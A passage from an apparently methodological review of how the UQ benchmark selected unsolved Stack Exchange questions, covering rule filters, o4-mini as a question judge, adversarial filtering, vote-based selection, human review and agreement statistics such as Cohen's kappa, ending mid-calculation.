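Abdelaziz's newer figures also show that acceptance rates vary more with the asker's reputation than with the topic. On the Ethereum site, the share of questions with an accepted answer ran from 19.8% for askers with fewer than 10 reputation points to 66.8% for those with at least 10,000. That gap is 47 percentage points, compared with 17 between the best and worst of 22 topics. Newcomers may accept answers less often, so the gap may overstate how much help they miss. Over the same decade, the share of new questions that never got any answer rose from 12% to 31%, so a growing share meets UQ's zero-answer rule.

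Some questions with no posted answer have already been solved. Mondal and colleagues read 400 questions, half of them unanswered, and found that 5% of the unanswered ones had a working solution in the comments and 8% had comments sending the asker to another site. They drew the questions from tags with unusually high or low answer rates, so neither figure applies to Stack Overflow as a whole. *How Do I Refactor This?* (2021) covers 259 unanswered posts about restructuring code, most of which had received a response in the comments, typically a brief suggestion or a link. A check for long comments, or for links to other posts, would find many of these cases with little computation.

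### Votes as a measure of difficulty

Researchers who study these sites usually treat votes as a sign of popularity. *Towards an Improved Understanding of Software Vulnerability Assessment Using Data-Driven Approaches* (2022) follows earlier work in measuring a topic's popularity by its average views, net votes, favourites and comments. It measures difficulty by how many questions have an accepted answer, how long that answer took, and the ratio of answers to views.

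These measures of difficulty cannot rank UQ's candidates. None of the posts has an accepted answer or a waiting time, and the ratio of answers to views is zero whether 200 people or 200,000 saw the post. Two more elaborate methods, *QDEE* (Sun, Moosavi and colleagues, 2018) and *DiffQue* (2019), estimate difficulty from networks of users and the questions they ask and answer, but an unanswered post supplies little of that information. For new questions, QDEE relies partly on wording instead.

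It is unclear whether questions with higher net votes are more likely to be answered. Saha and colleagues found that the proportion of answered questions rose with the net vote. Mondal and colleagues report that about 99% of questions with negative scores had answers, compared with 89% of those with positive scores. The findings probably conflict because Stack Exchange automatically deletes many unanswered questions with negative scores, so later copies of the data don't contain them.

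Votes may be a better guide to quality on MathOverflow, where many voters are research mathematicians. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes work by the psychologists Tausczik and Pennebaker, who found that users with more published papers or a higher reputation on the site received higher ratings for their posts. Experienced mathematicians may ask better questions, and voters may also favour names they recognise, but neither explanation makes votes a measure of difficulty.

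High views and votes are more useful as evidence that people tried to solve a problem. Neglected problems can be easy even when they are unsolved. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, most of which had probably received little attention. The models settled 147 (30%) on a budget of $50 per attempt. With $200 per attempt, the best model settled 44% of a random subset of 100. Access to 476,000 research papers did not improve the results on that subset, so the models were probably not just looking up known proofs.

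UQ's minimums for views and votes should remove many of these neglected questions. But a question can have many views and few attempts to answer it, because most people who open it may be looking for an answer themselves.

### One post through the rules

Suppose that in May 2018 a user of Retrocomputing, a site about old computers, asks "How did the Meridian 16 detect copied cassettes?" (Both the post and the computer are invented.) By the 2025 download, the post has 1,840 views, 14 net upvotes and no answers. It contains no images, and its only tags are "copy-protection" and "cassette".

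Suppose also that the minimums for this site are 500 views and 8 net upvotes. The post is seven years old, and its 1,840 views and 14 votes clear both minimums. It has about 131 views per vote, far below the limit of 5,000. If it ranks 31st by votes among the site's 420 unanswered questions, it is in the top 7.4%. Its title and tags are acceptable, so it passes all nine rules.

Now change one detail at a time:

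- With the title "Why did the Meridian 16 reject copied cassettes?", it fails.
- If the asker adds a photograph of the computer, it fails.
- If someone answers "Probably a checksum, but I never owned one", it fails.
- If one of the computer's designers explains the whole scheme in a comment, it passes.

The new title, the photograph or the guess would each cause the rules to remove the question, even though it would be just as hard and still unsolved. The designer's comment does answer the question, but the rules cannot detect that.

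### Auditing the rejected posts

Nie and colleagues do not report how many posts each rule removed. They also do not report how many of the 2,966,084 posts that failed were good questions, so the recall of this stage is unknown.

To estimate the loss, a builder can draw a random sample of *n* rejected posts and have experts count the good ones, *k*, using the specification from the previous section. If the rules rejected *N* posts in all, then

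good questions lost ≈ *N* × *k*/*n*.

Reading a random sample of the surviving posts in the same way gives an estimate of *G*, the number of good questions kept. The recall of the rules is then *G*/(*G* + number of good questions lost).

Suppose experts read 1,000 of UQ's rejected posts and find 2 good ones. The estimated number of good questions rejected is then 2,966,084 × 2/1,000, or about 5,900. If 2,000 good questions passed the filters, recall is about 25%. Because the estimate is based on only 2 posts, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 700 to 21,000 questions, which puts recall between 9% and 74%.

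Even a sample with no good posts would not rule out a large loss. When a sample of *n* posts contains no good ones, the upper 95% limit on their share is about 3/*n*. For 1,000 posts that is 0.3%, which in a pool this large means up to about 8,900 lost questions, more than the 7,685 that passed UQ's question judges.

A useful audit therefore needs a larger sample, which language models can make affordable. UQ's question judges had already assessed 33,916 posts, so assessing a random 30,000 of those the rules rejected would cost slightly less. If just 78 of these (0.26%) passed, that rate would mean the rules had removed about as many posts the judges would pass as they had kept. Experts would then need to read all 78, because most could be mistakes by the judges, and some of the posts the judges failed, to see what the judges had missed.

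Abdelaziz used a similar division of labour to check topic labels on the Ethereum posts. Three language models from different companies reviewed 660 labels, 30 for each of the 22 topics, and at least two of the models flagged 90 labels. A manual check of those 90 found 43 real errors, 10 false alarms and 37 unclear cases. The labels were 87.9% accurate if the unclear cases count as errors, and 93.5% accurate if they count as correct.

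An audit of rejected posts needs to change two features of that check. Abdelaziz assumed that the 570 labels the models approved were correct, which is risky when the aim is to find rare exceptions. The accuracy figures also give every topic equal weight, although the largest has 18.7% of the labels and some have about 0.5%. To estimate a total, an audit has to weight each group by its size.

Sampling by group is still a good idea, and the most informative groups are posts that failed exactly one rule. If 20,000 posts failed only because their titles contained "why", and experts find 40 good ones in a sample of 400, the rule removed about 2,000 good questions, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,400 to 2,600. This estimate is precise enough to justify dropping the rule and sending those posts to the question judges, even if the loss across the whole pool remains uncertain.

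The experts should not see a post's votes, views or answer count, or know whether it passed. Otherwise they may call a post good for the same reasons the rules kept it. In the study by Mondal and colleagues, the readers knew which questions had answers. One of them therefore repeated part of the work without that information, and the ratings showed no significant inconsistency. For an audit, the simplest precaution is to mix rejected and surviving posts and show the experts only each post's title, body and site name.

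## Language models as judges of the questions

The rules left 33,916 posts, which nobody had yet checked for clarity or difficulty. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 2,800 hours. Nie and colleagues instead used two OpenAI models to check them: GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o4-mini, which reasons at length before it replies.

GPT-4o first tries to answer the post. The question judge, o4-mini, then receives GPT-4o's attempt and the post's title, body, tags and site name, but not the votes, views or comments. The judge rates the post and the attempt three times on five criteria.

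| Criterion | What o4-mini assesses | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Whether an expert would know exactly what the post asks | "Yes" all three times |
| Answerable | Whether the post could have a definite, verifiable solution in principle | "Yes" all three times |
| Objective | Whether a clear standard exists for marking an answer right or wrong | "Yes" all three times |
| Answer correctness | The chance that GPT-4o's attempt is correct and complete | Average of 40% or less |
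| Expert solvability | The chance that experts in the field could solve the question | Average of 70% or less |

A single "no" on clarity rejects a post, but the correctness estimates are averaged, which is less strict. Estimates of 20%, 30% and 70% average exactly 40%, so the post passes even though o4-mini once rated the attempt as probably right.

The paper's main text describes assessing each criterion independently with three calls, but the printed prompt covers all five criteria at once. Anyone repeating this stage has to choose between the two first. Including GPT-4o's attempt, the printed prompt requires four model calls per post, or about 136,000 in all, while separate calls for each criterion would require 16 per post, or about 543,000.

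The choice could affect the verdicts as well as the cost. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), a method for building document-search benchmarks, ranks candidate questions using a separate prompt for each criterion, because Cho and Lee consider a model's joint judgement of several criteria unstable. They also combine ranks and ignore the model's scores, which they describe as poorly calibrated. UQ's two percentage limits depend on such scores.

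### What the prompt asks for

Nie and colleagues begin the prompt by telling the judge that they want only questions that are difficult and "even unsolvable by human experts". Later, they ask whether the question has a definite solution, at least in principle. A question can satisfy both demands, as Fermat's Last Theorem did before anyone proved it.

The judge has no solution to check, so it must guess whether one exists. Experts may fail to answer a question because it is a deep open problem or because it is muddled. In both cases, GPT-4o's attempt will probably look wrong and the estimate of experts' chance of success will probably be low. Two of the five criteria therefore favour some muddled questions, and only the yes-or-no criteria can keep them out.

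The limit on expert solvability also doesn't match the stated aim. On the prompt's own scale, 0–29% is low and 30–69% is medium, so allowing an average of up to 70% admits posts that experts would probably solve, by the judge's estimate. The prompt also doesn't give the imagined experts a time limit. A specialist might have a 10% chance of solving a problem in an afternoon and a 90% chance in a year, and either number would be a reasonable estimate.

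Nie and colleagues tell the judge to reject questions with subjective answers, such as opinions, preferences or "reasons". This risks repeating the mistake of the rule against "why" in titles, since a proof can settle some questions that ask for a reason.

To estimate answer correctness, the judge has to grade GPT-4o's attempt without an answer key. It may discard a hard question because it accepted a wrong attempt, or keep an easy one because it rejected a right attempt. Accepting wrong attempts may be the more common mistake, since OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-4o, and models tend to overrate answers from their own developer's models.

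### What unanimity does

A post needs nine "yes" verdicts, three on each of three criteria. Suppose a good post gets a "yes" on 95% of calls for every criterion. If all nine verdicts are independent, it passes with probability

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63.

The judge is right 95% of the time and still loses more than a third of the good posts. If the three repeats always agree with one another, they amount to one verdict per criterion, and the probability is

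0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

A post might have one flaw, such as an undefined term, that the judge overlooks on 40% of calls. On the other two criteria it gets a "yes" 95% of the time, like the good post. It passes with probability 0.4³ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.05 if all the verdicts are independent, and 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36 if repeated verdicts on each criterion always agree.

| | Good post passes | Flawed post passes | Good share of survivors, if 30% of posts are good |
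|---|---|---|---|
| Independent repeats | 63% | 5% | 85% |
| Repeats that always agree | 86% | 36% | 50% |

Repeating the question helps a lot if the judge's mistakes are random, but not at all if it makes the same mistake every time. UQ falls somewhere between the two rows. Three calls to one model with the same prompt differ only through randomness in text generation, and a model that misreads a technical term will often misread it all three times. Nie and colleagues do not report how often the calls agreed. The post about the quantum statistics of branes got its nine "yes" verdicts even though its asker never explained what would count as a non-trivial example.

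Using different models as judges is a better way to get independent mistakes. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) used judges from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral AI in *CLAIMDB*, a benchmark for checking claims against large databases, and discarded a claim if any of the three objected. They left out OpenAI's models because GPT-5 had written the claims. Models from different companies can still share blind spots, but probably fewer than copies of the same model do.

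### The reported effects

The judge kept 7,685 posts, or 22.7%. Its average estimate of expert solvability fell from 77.8% before filtering to 32.2% among the posts it kept, and that of answer correctness fell from 51.2% to 14.1%. The proportions of posts rated clear, answerable and objective all rose to 100%. Nie and colleagues conclude from the drop in answer correctness that the questions "actually became harder".

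These numbers would look much the same whether or not that is true, because the model that chose the posts also supplied the measurements. Any systematic error in its ratings affects both. If o4-mini wrongly rates every question about category theory as very hard, too many of them will pass the filter, and its ratings will then make the surviving set look harder than it is.

Random error also exaggerates the change. If the judge's average estimate of answer correctness for each post were a random number between 0% and 100%, unrelated to the post, the average before filtering would be 50%. Keeping only the posts at 40% or below would lower the average to 20%. That is a drop of 30 points, compared with 37 for UQ, even though the remaining questions would be no harder than the rest.

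The judge's estimates are surely better than random, and a second round of ratings would show by how much. If the new ratings have the same spread as the old ones and a correlation of *r* with them, the drop in the new ratings should be roughly *r* times the original drop. With *r* = 0.6, answer correctness would fall from 51.2% to about 29%, rather than to 14.1%. A different model or a person should do the re-rating, because using the same model would remove only the random part of the exaggeration in the original drop.

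The 100% figures are uninformative because Nie and colleagues discarded every post that failed any of those criteria. Deciding each verdict by coin toss and keeping only posts with nine heads would also produce figures of 100%.

Before filtering, o4-mini on average gave GPT-4o a 51.2% chance of having correctly answered posts that had gone at least two years without an answer, and it gave experts a 77.8% chance. Either the rules let through a great many easy posts, which would make votes and views poor evidence of difficulty, or o4-mini's estimates were far too high, which would make them an unreliable basis for the two limits. Experts could find out which is true by marking a few hundred of GPT-4o's attempts.

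### How such filters compare with human readers

Nie and colleagues report no comparison between their question judge and human labels, so the best evidence comes from similar filters elsewhere.

Cho and Lee used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to filter facts extracted from documents and then to filter the questions that GPT-5 had written from those facts. A question failed if it missed any of five criteria, including clarity and answerability. Eight researchers used the same criteria as the model to review 240 decisions from each filter, half rejections and half acceptances.

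| | Fact filter | Question filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected items that really were bad | 69 of 120 (57.5%) | 61 of 120 (50.8%) |
| Accepted items that were bad | 8 of 120 (6.7%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) |
| Bad items in the sample that the filter caught | 69 of 77 (89.6%) | 61 of 73 (83.6%) |

Cho and Lee report precision of 57.5% and 50.8% and recall of 89.6% and 83.6% for detecting bad questions. Precision here is the share of rejected questions that were bad, so nearly half of the rejected questions were fine. Cho and Lee accept this because a flawed question damages a benchmark more than the loss of a sound one does.

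The recall figures depend on how Cho and Lee drew their sample. Half of it was rejected questions, regardless of how often the filter rejects questions in normal use. If the filter rejected only 10% of all questions, and the same shares of its rejections and acceptances were wrong, it would catch just 36% of the bad ones. Cho and Lee also describe the 20 bad questions that the filter accepted as 4.2% of the sample. Benchmark users see only accepted questions, and 20 of those 240, or 8.3%, were bad.

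If UQ's judge had the same error rates as the question filter, about 6,900 of the 7,685 posts it accepted would be good, and so would about 12,900 of the 26,231 it rejected. Its precision, the share of accepted posts that are good, would be 90%, but its recall, the share of good posts that it accepts, would be only 35%. A strict filter can therefore produce a set of mostly good questions while discarding most of the good ones available. UQ's judge may be better or worse than the question filter.

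Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They asked OpenAI's o1 to find invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its precision was 98%. The model saw the answer key and several sample replies. About 30 of the 100 questions were invalid, and 93.3% of the faults were in the marking, as when the automatic marker accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Only about one question (3.3% of the faults) was ambiguous, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well a judge can spot unclear wording.

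The 98% precision figure is also hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If o1 flagged all 30 invalid questions and one valid one, its precision would be 97%. If it flagged no valid questions, its precision would be 100%. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct. Truong and colleagues do not report recall.

Their main method works without a judge. It uses many models' graded answers to flag questions on which success doesn't correlate with success on the other questions. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. But the method needs an answer key, so it can't help with unsolved questions.

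Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tested 23 models on a task closer to UQ's, finding badly written multiple-choice questions with a checklist of 19 rules. They measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5 scored 0.50 on questions from AI benchmarks and 0.30 on student exams. On the exams its verdicts were 87% accurate, which sounds good until one learns that flaws were rare and that answering "not flawed" every time would have been 93% accurate.

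Smaller checks give similarly mixed results. On questions about Indonesian culture, *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026) reports that people approved 78% of the questions a model accepted, and that the model accepted 82% of the questions people approved. Agreement was weaker on bad questions than on good ones. In *DKL* (2026), a filter using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B removed about 71% of the question-and-answer pairs that people had called ill-formed. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) reports that people and a GPT-5 filter agreed on 70% of items, but the sample had only 30 items, so the true rate could be from about 52% to 83%.

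Given these results, a question judge probably improves a pool of questions but probably can't replace human readers. UQ's judge, o4-mini, also had a harder task than the judges in *RARE*, *Fantastic Bugs* and *DKL*, because it had only GPT-4o's attempt to work from, while they had a source text or a reference answer.

### Selecting against a particular model

The limit on answer correctness removes posts that GPT-4o seems to have solved. Removing items that are easy for a chosen model (the adversary) is called adversarial filtering. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar screen. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, which explains why early scores were low.

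Part of such a low score is luck. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions on any attempt. It fails about 800 of them on the first try, and the builder keeps those. It scores zero on these by construction, but on a second try it will solve about 160 of them, or 20%, so the filter has not made the set any harder. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, note that models' replies vary between runs, which gives low but non-zero scores on retesting.

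Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the lasting effects with 18 adversaries and four language-understanding datasets. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. The adversary converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using those numbers.
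3. It removes every test item that most of the classifiers get right.
4. It repeats the process until few items are left to remove.

The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries produced harder sets. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

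However, the models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary. A model usually fell several places on a set filtered with a version of itself, and never rose. Part of this instability is expected, because a few lucky answers can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. The models in the study were also much smaller than today's, and AFLite had correct labels, whereas UQ has only a judge's estimate.

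A filter built around one model may also let through questions that a better model can answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. To remove those that a model could answer from the options alone, he hid the question text, had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess each answer eight times with the options in random orders, and dropped any question it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions, also without seeing their text.

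Guessing from options is not the same as solving a problem, but the result is a warning for UQ. The filter establishes only that in 2025 o4-mini rated GPT-4o's one attempt at a question as wrong, so somebody has to measure the difficulty again for newer models. None of GPT-4o's answers to the final 500 questions passed UQ's answer validator, but it might have done nearly as badly without the filter, since other models released around the same time or later also passed very few.

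#### Hard questions and broken ones

Adversarial filtering can also raise the proportion of faulty items in a dataset. Phang and colleagues had five human labels for each item in two of their datasets, and the stronger the adversary, the less the labellers agreed about the items that survived. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter does not separate the three.

This effect can be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the questions submitted to an exam have a wrong answer key, and a model solves 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 questions, the filter keeps 19 of the 95 sound ones. It also keeps all five faulty ones, because the model's answers never match their keys. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

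Something like this may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers 99 of the exam's physics questions in detail, and 16 of them had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Nobody has shown that the screening caused these errors, since there is no comparable error rate for the questions it rejected.

UQ has no answer key, but vague wording can make a question look harder than it is, as an error in an answer key can. If a post leaves out a condition, GPT-4o and o4-mini may fill the gap differently, and o4-mini may then mark GPT-4o's answer down, so the post counts as hard. This is a reason to apply the clarity criterion first, without showing the judge any attempted answer, and to measure difficulty only on the posts that pass.

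#### Reducing the dependence on one model

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries, which should spread the disadvantage more evenly. Disputed items would still be a problem, because all their adversaries tended to select them. The researchers also advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the models that filtered it.

A builder can test for bias by leaving some models out of the filter. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) describes such a test for a set of harmful medical requests, chosen because at least two of five model families had refused them. If the selection favoured those families, they should all look safer than three models outside the filter. For UQ, bias from the filter should instead make GPT-4o do worse than its results on other benchmarks would suggest.

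Comparing models with people also helps. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) reports that Bamboogle, a set of questions meant to be hard for models, includes questions on which models do better than humans. A person should also read the questions that remain after filtering. In *HEUREKABENCH*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) automatically removed questions that models could answer from memory, then checked the rest by hand for invented content and duplicates.

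### Calibrating a question judge

Before running a judge on tens of thousands of posts, a builder can compare it with experts on a few hundred. Theologitis and colleagues checked their panel of judges this way, labelling 300 claims by hand and using half to adjust the prompt and the other half for a final test. They told the judges to answer "no" when unsure, because they preferred losing good claims to keeping bad ones. On the test half, the panel rejected every claim that the human labellers had rejected.

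However, there were only four such claims, and catching all four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 40%. A random sample often contains too few bad items to measure how well a judge catches them. The procedure below avoids this problem by sampling acceptances and rejections separately.

1. **Draw the sample.** Run a first version of the judge on the whole pool, or on a large random part of it. Then pick, say, 400 posts that it accepts and 400 that it rejects, at random within each group. Record how likely each post was to be picked, so that the same sample can be used to score later versions of the judge.
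2. **Label it.** Have two experts in the right subject label every post separately on clarity, answerability and checkability, without seeing the judge's verdict. Work out kappa for each criterion. If the experts often disagree, rewrite the criterion before blaming the judge. Then have them settle the remaining disagreements together.
3. **Adjust the judge on half the sample.** Try separate prompts for each criterion, judges from different companies, and versions without GPT-4o's attempt or the statement about unsolvable questions. Record how often repeated calls agree. If they nearly always do, spend the money on a second model.
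4. **Check the percentages.** Collect posts from the same sites whose answers experts have confirmed. Let a model attempt them, and have the judge estimate its correctness without seeing the confirmed answers. About 40% of the attempts rated near 40% should turn out to be right. Use recent posts where possible, because the models may have memorised older answers.
5. **Choose the limits.** Work out precision and recall at several cut-offs. A builder with plenty of reviewers can afford a loose filter, while one with few reviewers needs a strict one.
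6. **Test once on the other half.** Don't change the prompt or the limits after seeing the result. Weight each group by its real size.

The weighting in the last step matters a great deal. Suppose the final test on UQ's pool covers 200 accepted posts, of which 150 are good, and 200 rejected posts, of which 30 are good. Precision is 150/200, or 75%. It is tempting to calculate recall as 150/180, or 83%, but the judge rejected more than three times as many posts as it accepted. The estimated number of good posts is

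- accepted: 7,685 × 150/200 ≈ 5,760
- rejected: 26,231 × 30/200 ≈ 3,930

and recall is 5,760/(5,760 + 3,930), or about 59%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 67%.

If two experts each label all 800 posts at 15 minutes per post, the work will take about 400 hours. A builder who can't get that much expert time could calibrate the judge on the largest subject alone, which for UQ is mathematics, and report the result for that subject only. If a company later replaces or updates the judge model, the builder can run the new version on the same labeled posts to see whether its precision and recall have changed.

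## Human review of the questions

UQ's question judge left 7,685 posts, and Nie and colleagues wanted to select 500 of them. In the final stage, they asked human reviewers, whom they describe as PhD-level annotators, to read candidate posts. Reviewers saw each post with its votes, views and other data, and one answer each from OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

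Nie and colleagues asked the reviewers to use their discretion. The reviewers discarded remaining duplicates and posts that were nearly trivial, off topic or against policy. The paper includes no review form for this stage, and it doesn't give the number of reviewers or how often they agreed.

### What model answers add

Model answers can reveal a flaw in a question. For example, when asked about the first road from Sweden to Finland, two models gave dates for different events.

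*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions. Many contributors revised their questions after reading models' replies to them. A language model then reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. After emailing the contributors, the organisers revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed three.

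Unlike authors who write their own questions, reviewers of unsolved questions don't know the answers, so a fluent wrong answer can make a hard question look easy. If o3 writes two confident pages ending in a proof, a reviewer with ten minutes may discard the question as solved. Such answers are often wrong. When people later checked answers that had passed the automatic validator for 91 UQ questions, they accepted answers to only 10 of those questions.

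Nie and colleagues suggest that a question may be hard if the models' answers are clearly wrong or invented, but a muddled question also attracts bad answers. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-review of Humanity's Last Exam, experts may instead recheck a question for missing information or hidden conventions when several strong models all fail on it.

A recent audit supports that suspicion. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six benchmarks. In one, a set of 50 expert-written problems on condensed matter theory, they corrected the problem or its reference solution in 29 items and dropped another item. After these changes, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which eliminated about two-thirds of its apparent failures.

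Even an expert may lean towards an answer they have already seen. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models make decisions that fit a given character. Three experts, who could not see the answer key, all chose the expected option on 157 of 176 questions. On the remaining 19, a fourth expert compared the expected option with the others and approved it every time. The key may well have been right, since two of the three experts had agreed with it on each of those questions, but a bias towards the expected answer would also lead the fourth expert to approve it.

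For these reasons, a reviewer should judge a question's wording before reading any answer to it, and record that judgement.

### How votes decided the last cut

On nine sites, Nie and colleagues made most or all of the final selections by votes alone.

| Site | Selection rule | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathOverflow | Top 200 by net upvotes | 200 |
| Mathematics | Top 90 | 90 |
| Theoretical Computer Science | Top 40 | 40 |
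| Science Fiction & Fantasy | Top 35 | 35 |
| Stack Overflow | At least 10 net upvotes | 18 |
| Computer Science | At least 10 | 12 |
| Mathematica | At least 10 | 8 |
| Physics | At least 10 | 6 |
| Cryptography | Top 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **414** |

These rules account for 414 of the 500 questions (83%). Reviewers picked another 18 from Mathematics, and the other 68 came mostly from smaller sites, where reviewers considered both votes and content. Reviewers therefore chose at most 86 questions by judging their content. They may also have looked at some of the 414, but the paper describes no step in which they could overrule the ranking.

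Nie and colleagues justify the rules by arguing that busy sites are already heavily moderated, so the top unanswered questions there very likely have the desired properties. They also acknowledge that their budget for human review was modest, and that more review might reduce their reliance on votes and views.

Site moderators remove many off-topic, duplicate and unclear posts. But they moderate the whole site, so their work is no reason to prefer the post ranked 200th to the one ranked 300th. They also aren't responsible for establishing that a question is still unsolved or that someone could check an answer.

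The posts discussed earlier show that the vote rules can admit flawed questions. All six Physics questions qualified by votes, including the vague one about branes. All 35 Science Fiction & Fantasy questions did too, including the one about the Europa comic, which was not open. But votes also selected the excellent colouring problem from MathOverflow, and reviewers picked the ambiguous road question by hand.

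A few examples can't establish how often either method fails. To estimate that, two specialists could read a random 100 of the 414 posts without seeing their votes. If they rejected 20, the rejection rate for all 414 would probably be between 13% and 29%. Reading the other 86 in the same way would show whether human review had worked any better than voting.

#### The diamond subset

Nie and colleagues also selected 25 questions as a higher-quality "diamond" subset. A question from Mathematics needed at least 2,000 views and 75 net upvotes, while the vote threshold for MathOverflow was 50. Nine of the 25 came from Mathematics, seven from Theoretical Computer Science, six from MathOverflow, and one each from Physics, Puzzling, and Science Fiction & Fantasy.

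These 25 questions received extra human review to catch problems the filters had missed, which is an improvement on the main set. However, popularity still determined which questions were eligible. There is also little sign that the subset is harder. Answers from OpenAI's o3-pro passed the automatic validator on 3 of the 25 questions (12%), compared with 75 of all 500 (15%). With so few questions, the true difference could be large in either direction.

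### Stricter review designs

The name "diamond" comes from GPQA, whose builders selected their own diamond subset by having people attempt the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. Experts with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65% on the 448 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they averaged over 30 minutes per question and could search the web.

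The diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. When two experts separately reach the same answer, the question is probably clear and its answer checkable. The non-experts' failure suggests that answering these questions takes more than a search engine. A question's vote count is much weaker evidence that it is clear, checkable or hard to look up.

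UQ could not use the same test, because a question is no longer unsolved once two experts answer it correctly. But a builder can still have two experts restate the question separately and compare their versions, as in the earlier specification. A skilled non-expert can also spend half an hour looking for an existing answer.

Humanity's Last Exam had far more questions to review. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 defeated the models and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. The review had two rounds:

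1. One to three reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5 and wrote feedback, which the author used to improve it. Reviewers could also answer "unsure".
2. The organisers and a group of the best reviewers scored the stronger questions again, with the earlier feedback in front of them, and approved the final set.

The instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per review. At that rate, the first round took between 650 hours (one three-minute review per question) and 3,250 hours (three five-minute reviews per question). Reviewers could skip verifying a solution if it would take more than five minutes, so they could check a question's form and level more reliably than its correctness.

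Phan and colleagues then audited two samples of 200 questions and let the question writers respond to objections. After the first audit, they revised or removed questions with common faults. After the second, they estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the true rate could be between about 11% and 21%. Some of these disputes concern the answer key rather than the question.

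A further audit covered biology, chemistry and health. Experts disputed about 18% of the questions when several reviewers and each question's author could discuss them, and 25% when a single objection was enough. Discussion sometimes resolved an objection because another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-written science questions, drops any question on which the writer and a reviewer can't agree.

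UQ can use the review rounds and discussion from Humanity's Last Exam, but not its scoring guide, because many of UQ's mathematics questions are requests for a proof. Under that guide, such requests are usually bad questions and should score 0, since a program can't mark the answers.

### How often experts agree

Qualified reviewers can disagree about whether a question belongs in a test. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five specialists reviewed 5,205 candidate questions on the mathematics of wireless communication. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to include a question only 64.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.164, not far above the chance level of zero. In 45.2% of the disagreements, one reviewer gave a score of 2 and the other a 3, on either side of the cut-off, so a vague boundary explains part of the disagreement.

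Agreement was higher in other reviews. In the physics audit, two reviewers agreed on 71% of 196 questions and a third decided the other 56. The reviewers had seen the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI, which may have increased their agreement. In *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), three reviewers with medical expertise rated the quality of 30 questions from 1 to 5. Any two reviewers gave the same rating 71.1% of the time on average, and all three gave the same rating to 56.7% of the questions.

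Agreement was much higher in *MTBBench* (2025), where ten experts reviewed 45 questions about cancer care. Pairs of experts agreed on 94% of their ratings on average, with a mean kappa of 0.81. But these questions had already been through several rounds of internal checks, and the experts had only three options: good as is, needs minor rewording, or inappropriate. Raw Stack Exchange posts are more like the wireless candidates, so reviewers will probably disagree about them often.

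#### Choosing a statistic

Kappa can be misleading when reviewers accept almost everything. Suppose two reviewers give these verdicts on 100 questions:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 91 | 4 |
| **A rejects** | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 questions. Each accepts 95%, so kappa puts chance agreement at 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

*κ* = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

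The biomedical paper prefers measures by the statistician Kilem Gwet for this reason. For two reviewers and two possible verdicts, Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2*π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of questions accepted. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and

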